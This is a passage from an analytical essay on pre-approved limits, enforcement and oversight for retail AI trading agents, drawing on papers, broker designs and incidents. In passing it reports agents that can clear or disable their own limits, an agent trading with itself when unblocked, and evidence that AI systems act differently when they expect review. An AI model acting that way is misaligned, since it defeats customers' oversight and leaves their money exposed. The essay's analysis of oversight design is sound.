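2. Software can check those limits before an order goes out.
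3. Enforced limits cap the harm when the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it.
4. Within the limits, the agent keeps enough freedom to be useful.

The closest published version of this argument is about professional investors. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post giving its author's opinion, not the institute's, argues that once an agent trades by itself, the critical decision becomes how to design the limits, thresholds and rules for involving a person, rather than the trade itself. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives investment advisers similar advice: "Give agents a job, not freedom." For retail customers, Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* recommends hard limits and a small dedicated account, but also tells customers to keep order previews on, so it doesn't rely on limits alone.

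The way professional firms pre-approve parameters doesn't transfer easily to a retail account. In an investment firm, one person can propose a limit, a risk team can challenge it and a committee can approve it. The blog post's approach depends on this separation, and the post says no single team should be able to increase an agent's autonomy quietly. A retail customer has to propose, challenge and approve the limit alone, often on a phone.

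### Can customers judge limits better than trades?

Setting limits takes much less of the customer's time than approving each trade. An agent that makes five trades a day makes 1,260 a year, and reading each proposal for 30 seconds would take ten and a half hours. Spending 20 minutes on the limits every 90 days takes about 80 minutes a year. Setting limits also involves questions that customers can answer without studying a company, such as how much they can afford to lose, when they need the money and whether they are willing to borrow.

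But many customers may never answer these questions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many of them kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few employees had chosen when they had to sign up themselves. In *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a report for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues expect similar behaviour with financial agents. They warn that people worn down by consent notices accept default settings without understanding what they are authorising, and that many overestimate how much oversight they keep.

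A questionnaire about risk may not solve the problem. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, reviewed 11 tools that advisers used to measure customers' attitude to risk, and found that nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results. It also criticised advisers who asked how customers felt about risk but not how much they could afford to lose. Quick and colleagues add that consumers may not be clear about their own goals or appetite for risk, in which case even a well-designed questionnaire has little to measure.

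Defaults can also protect people. The crypto wallet MetaMask recommends its restrictive "Guard Mode" to most users, and MetaMask's *Trading modes* explains that an automated setup gets this mode if nobody specifies one. At Coinbase, by contrast, an agent's orders have no cap until the customer sets one. A broker that earns money from each order has a reason to set generous default limits.

The objection also applies to per-trade approval, since a customer who accepts default limits without reading them would probably approve trades without reading them too. The premise only requires customers to judge limits better than they judge trades. Still, one careless limit can let through hundreds of bad trades, compared with one for a careless approval. Brokers could help by stating each limit as a possible loss in dollars. "If your largest holding fell 40% overnight, you would lose $600" is easier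 to judge than "maximum position: 15%". There seems to be no study that directly compares how well customers judge limits and trades, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

### Do brokers actually enforce limits?

In February, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger but sent everything it held, which it said was worth about $250,000. The agent's builder had told it to "make no mistakes", according to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money*. A hard limit of $100 per transfer would have stopped the payment.

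Such limits are simple to build, but many services don't have them. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 systems for trading options with AI agents, including the interfaces of eight brokers and trading platforms. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit outside the model before the order went out. Seven more had a limit that the agent could clear or disable. Only three of the eight broker interfaces enforced a limit outside the model. These counts rely on public documents and code, so they may miss checks that brokers run privately.

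Software also can't check every kind of parameter. It can check an order against a $500 cap, but not against an aim such as "avoid speculative companies". A language model could turn that aim into a list of permitted stocks, but *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this makes a part of the system that people expect to be consistent less predictable. The customer can avoid most of that problem by having the model write the list once, then reading and approving it. The aim still influences which stocks the agent buys from the list, but nothing enforces it.

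*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests controls on trading agents in a simulated market and shows that checking each order separately can miss an excessive total. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a more complete set of checks for agents that trade on prediction markets, where people bet on events. One caps each trade, another caps the total at stake, and a third caps the money spread across different contracts on the same event, which prevents an agent from making one large bet in several small pieces. A stock broker could similarly cap the total an agent invests across companies in one industry, if it had a reliable way to group them.

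### Which losses pass every check?

A cap on order size limits the loss on a stock bought with cash, but not on every kind of trade. Wang and Saxena give an example with put options on a stock trading near $100. An agent sells a put that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the buyer chooses, and buys another put that lets it sell them at $95. It receives $1 a share for the pair. The most it can lose is

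($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the second put, and still collects $1 a share, the maximum loss becomes

($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900.

An order to sell a call option without owning the shares can look no larger than a less risky order, and it brings in money at first, but the possible loss is unlimited because the share price has no ceiling. Thirteen systems could incur an unlimited loss, including four that capped order size. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the largest possible loss on each order and reject any order above the customer's maximum. Only four of the 22 systems that could place orders did this. Some brokers avoid the problem by forbidding the trade. Robinhood, for example, does not let its agents sell uncovered options.

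Permitted stock trades can also add up to a loss the customer never meant to risk. CFA Institute describes a portfolio that gradually becomes concentrated even though no single trade breaches a limit. Heavy turnover and overnight price gaps can cost several times the daily loss limit without a breach. Limits on one account also can't prevent many agents from making the same trade at once, which Finder calls a structural risk that individual safeguards can't address.

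A more basic objection is that if the agent can only buy stocks with cash, a small dedicated account already caps the loss at the deposit, even under full delegation. Additional limits must provide some further benefit to justify the effort of setting them.

Spending limits mostly give the customer time to notice a problem. If the earlier $1,000 account had its $300 weekly limit but no list of permitted stocks, a false news story about a worthless stock could cost $300 before a customer who checks weekly noticed, instead of the whole $1,000. For a customer who never checks, the limit only delays the loss, which would reach $1,000 in the fourth week. Limits on what the agent may buy don't depend on the customer's attention in the same way, because they block the worthless stock if it isn't on the list.

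### How much usefulness do limits cost?

Nandi and colleagues measured how much limits reduced an agent's trading in their simulated market. They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to offer to buy and sell the same asset continuously, as professional market makers do to earn money. Controls on its orders reduced its completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule about how many different prices the agent could quote at once, and only 9 exceeded the cap on total size. The reduction therefore came mostly from one restrictive rule, and a different set of limits might reduce trading much less. Few retail customers ask an agent to do this job, and the results don't show how limits affect investment returns.

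Pre-approved limits cost a retail customer money only if the agent can find good trades, some of which the limits will block. Blocking an unskilled agent's trades may save money. Tests of language-model agents have so far given customers little reason to expect much skill, so tight limits seem likely to cost them little.

That defence creates a new problem, because a customer whose agent has no skill at picking trades could use a fixed rule instead. Pre-approved parameters make most sense for work that needs some interpretation but no skill at prediction. An agent might decide which of three similar funds to buy with this week's savings, or postpone a purchase because the company has announced a merger that the customer's rule didn't anticipate. This is a smaller job than the "grow my account" instruction that brokers encourage in their marketing, and an agent can do it within narrow limits.

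### Limits that widen or go out of date

Customers get annoyed when a limit rejects an order, and they can stop the rejections by raising the limit. In a post, CFA Institute calls the result governance drift, in which people widen parameters to avoid interruptions and never tighten them again. Its example is Two Sigma, an American investment firm that paid $90 million to settle SEC charges in January 2025, after a researcher had altered its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The case shows that weak controls can go unnoticed for a long time even at a sophisticated firm. It is weaker evidence for drift, because the researcher changed the models instead of gradually widening approved limits.

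If a customer keeps widening the limits, the agent eventually has what amounts to full authority over the account. The customer can test for this by working out what the limits would allow on the worst day. If the agent could put the whole account into one volatile asset before the customer next checks it, the limits add little protection.

Limits can also become too loose even if nobody changes them. If a customer allows $1,500 in a stock with 20% annual volatility and its volatility doubles to 40%, the same $1,500 carries twice the risk. The customer's life changes too. Quick and colleagues list failure to update goals among the reasons an agent may stop serving its user. An expiry date forces a decision, but a customer who taps "renew" every 90 days is approving out of habit again. The renewal screen would be more useful if it showed what had changed since the last approval, such as the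 size of the account, the volatility of its holdings and how often the agent had reached a limit.

### Does one broad consent shift the blame?

Zheng and colleagues expect that when people set goals and limits in advance and stop supervising each step, more failures will come from errors in the design than from errors in carrying it out. At ExxonMobil, the designers work for the company that is responsible for the system, but in a brokerage account the customer sets the limits, so almost any loss can look like the customer's mistake. If the customer complains, the broker can point out that the customer approved 20 companies and the agent bought stock in one of them.

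Quick and colleagues explain that the US laws protecting people from unauthorised card payments and transfers generally don't cover transactions by someone the consumer authorised to use the card. The consumer bears the initial loss and must pursue that person to recover it. These laws don't govern stock trades, but an agent with one broad consent raises the same difficulty. Insurance on US brokerage accounts doesn't cover bad trades either. According to Boston 25 News, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets are missing, but not trading losses at a solvent broker.

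However, a customer who agrees to a limit doesn't agree to every trade within it. Someone who lets a human manager invest in 20 companies hasn't agreed to a careless choice among them. On this view, the customer is responsible for choosing the limits, the broker for enforcing them, and whoever supplies the agent for the quality of the agent's choices. That division seems fair, but brokers' current terms don't follow it. Requiring approval for each trade doesn't solve the problem either, since the customer's confirmation gives the broker an even stronger defence.

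### The alternatives

**Approving every trade.** The connection provider CrossTrade argues in *What We Mean by Agentic Trading, and What We Do Not Mean* that a customer should confirm every order that can't be undone: "The pause is the safety system." But its own product relies on the prompt to make a trade-enabled agent pause, so the agent could fail to pause. The South African stockbroker Prescient also wants AI to assist people before it acts for them, because a person can question a poor recommendation, while an autonomous agent's error may enter the system before anyone sees it.

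Zhang's experiment supports this position. The two strategy changes that the operator rejected had passed every automatic check. The agent wanted to buy semiconductor stocks near their current price after a rise. The operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for a fall. A position cap could not have accounted for that disagreement. Nobody knows whether the operator was right, but the decision was the operator's to make. Waiting for the operator caused delays, with a median of 8.8 hours between a proposal and the decision.

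Approval doesn't replace limits, though. Wang and Saxena observe that it controls how often an agent acts, not how much one order can lose. A customer shown only the sale of a put and the small payment it brings in may not realise that the protective option is missing.

Finder suggests rule-based tools for cautious investors, who can see in advance what the tools will do. For someone who invests $200 a month in an index fund, a fixed rule is better than an agent with limits, because the instruction needs no interpretation and letting the agent choose only adds risk. Rules do worse when the instruction needs judgement about events that the customer can't list beforehand.

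One objection to pre-approved parameters is that informed adults should be free to give an agent full authority. They may already put $1,250 into one volatile stock without justifying it to anyone. If they understand that an agent could lose the money, and can afford to lose it, it is hard to see why a broker should forbid them to use one this way. This is a good argument for offering full delegation, but not for making it the default, because a customer who leaves the settings unchanged hasn't made an informed choice. Customers also can't be very well informed while brokers don't publish how such accounts perform after costs.

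MetaMask lets users choose a "Beast Mode" that removes the list of permitted recipients and the daily limit on outgoing money, but still blocks or asks about transactions that look malicious. The user must confirm the switch to Beast Mode through a separate channel, while switching back takes effect immediately. Brokers could copy this arrangement, which makes it harder to give an agent more freedom than to take it away.

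**Professional discretionary management.** Investment managers have long chosen trades within written guidelines that their clients approved. The client also gets a firm with a duty to find out what suits them. A robo-adviser that charges 0.25% a year would cost $25 on a $10,000 account, compared with $630 in trading costs in the earlier example of an agent that trades five times a day. Professional management is probably the better service for most long-term savers, but it suits people who want to test their own ideas much less well. It also doesn't remove every dispute about responsibility, even when the firm is registered. Coinbase Advisor is a registered investment adviser, but Boston 25 News reports that its terms make customers fully responsible for their trading.

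### Asking only about exceptions

An agent could act alone within its limits and ask the customer about anything outside them. MetaMask's Guard Mode works this way. The user lists permitted networks, addresses and recipients, and limits how much money can leave the wallet over a rolling 24 hours. When the agent attempts a transaction outside these limits, the software pauses the job until the user answers a request sent by email or in the mobile app. The user must also approve any increase in the 24-hour limit.

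This could make approval more effective, because the customer sees fewer requests and a larger share of them deserve attention. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposed trades are faulty. If 50 of those trades still go to the customer under the limits, including 12 of the faulty ones, nearly one request in four is faulty, instead of one in 50. The table reuses the earlier catch rates of 80% for careful reading and 30% for skimming.

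| Method | Trades the customer reads | Time | Faulty trades stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trade, read carefully | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 16 of 20 |
| Every trade, skimmed | 1,000 | 50 minutes | 6 of 20 |
| Exceptions only, read carefully | 50 | 25 minutes | About 10 of 20 |

The result depends on how well the limits pick out faulty trades. If the 50 exceptions contained only one faulty trade, as a random selection would, the customer could stop at most that one. Eight faulty trades in the example also go through without the customer being asked. Hard limits restrict the size of these trades, but the customer would never be asked about a small mistake that the agent repeats every day.

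When an agent asks to exceed a limit, the screen should distinguish between approving that one trade and changing the limit for all later trades. Otherwise, exceptions can easily loosen the agent's limits over time without the customer intending it. CFA Institute suggests that investment committees regularly review how often an agent operates near its limits and how often people override it. A broker could show retail customers the same figures once a month.

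### Widening authority as the agent builds a record

Customers might start with narrow limits and relax them if the agent performs well. Prescient wants firms to build trust through "consistent use, measurable evidence and control" before extending automation, and Zheng and colleagues favour steps that an organisation can reverse. But it is hard to choose evidence that shows whether an agent should have wider limits.

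#### Returns

Profit is the obvious measure and a poor one. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average yearly return above the return on cash, divided by its volatility. A strategy that beats cash by 5 percentage points a year with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic, a standard measure of whether an average differs from zero by more than luck would explain, is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2. The time needed is therefore

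(2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 years.

Even an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which few investors sustain, would need four years to show that it beats cash. Beating cash doesn't prove skill, because a plain index fund is also likely to do so over 16 years. Showing that an agent beats the market usually takes longer.

A customer who widens an agent's limits after one profitable year will make many mistakes. If returns follow a normal distribution, an agent with no skill has a 50% chance of beating cash in a given year and gaining wider limits, while one with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 31% chance of falling short and being held back. Zhang didn't report the trading agent's return, reasoning that seven and a half weeks was too short to support a claim about performance either way.

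#### Compliance

Whether an agent follows its instructions becomes clear much sooner. Suppose it makes 300 independent trades and never tries to breach a limit. If its true breach rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The customer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. At five trades a day, the 300 clean trades needed take 60 trading days, or about three months. This standard is not very demanding, since a 1% rate over 1,260 trades a year would still mean about 13 attempted breaches. Getting below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trades, or nearly two and a half years.

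The calculation also assumes that the trades are independent and made under the same conditions. If the agent chooses five trades together each morning, 300 trades may provide little more evidence than 60 separate decisions, and 60 clean decisions only show that the rate is below about 5%. A record from a calm market is weak evidence of how the agent will trade in a crash, and the count should restart whenever the model, tools or instructions change. Models may change every few months, so a customer may never collect 3,000 trades under the same conditions.

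If hard limits reject every breaching order, the account will show no breaches however badly the agent behaves. Nandi and colleagues found that Sonnet 5.5, with no reminder about conduct in its instructions, accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when nothing blocked such orders, and in none of 30 when the controls did. They conclude that an absence of alerts alone doesn't establish an agent's compliance. Brokers would therefore need to count the orders the software rejected and show customers those rejections as well as the trades.

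Supervision can also distort the record if an agent performs differently when it expects a person to review its work. Quick and colleagues mention some evidence that AI systems do this, so three clean months under per-trade approval might not predict how the agent will behave without it.

Even a genuine record of compliance shows only that the agent follows instructions, not that it chooses good trades. Such a record could justify fewer approval requests for trades of the same size, but not doubling the money at risk. The amount at risk should depend on what the customer can afford to lose.

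An agent's authority should also be able to shrink automatically, as in Shajari's design. In Zhang's system, if the account had fallen far enough below its highest value, the agent would have needed approval for its strategy changes again until the operator reset the system. It could have kept trading in the meantime. The account never fell that far, so the safeguard remains untested.

### Matching authority to consequence and reversibility

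A record treats all of an agent's actions alike, although some mistakes are much worse than others. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes setting authority by how serious an action is, how easily someone can reverse it and how well an independent check can verify it. Minor, reversible actions with strong checks can run automatically within limits. For serious actions that are hard to reverse, a person should give approval even when the checks are strong, and make the decision when they are weak. Sisodia says firms should automate trading later than tasks such as summarising documents.

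However, "trading" covers very different actions, and a customer could apply the same reasoning to each. The assignments below are one reasonable way to do that.

| Action | Likely harm if it is wrong | Can the customer undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying $100 of a large company with cash | Usually a few dollars if the customer notices within a day | Mostly, by selling at the current price | The agent acts within limits |
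| Buying a $100 option | Up to the full $100 | Partly, because the gap between buying and selling prices is often wide | The agent acts within a small separate budget |
| Selling shares with a large taxable gain | A tax bill, and missed gains if the price rises | Not fully, because buying the shares back doesn't cancel the tax | The agent asks first |
| Selling an uncovered option | Many times the payment received, or an unlimited amount | Only at a price that may already have moved sharply | The broker blocks it |
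| Raising the agent's limits | Larger losses on every later trade | The limits yes, the trades made under them no | Only the customer can do it |

This arrangement gives one agent several degrees of authority in the same account, so the customer has more settings to understand. A broker could make this easier by supplying the table as a default. The measure of a trade's consequence also has to include the running total of purchases, so that an agent making many small ones must eventually ask the customer for approval.
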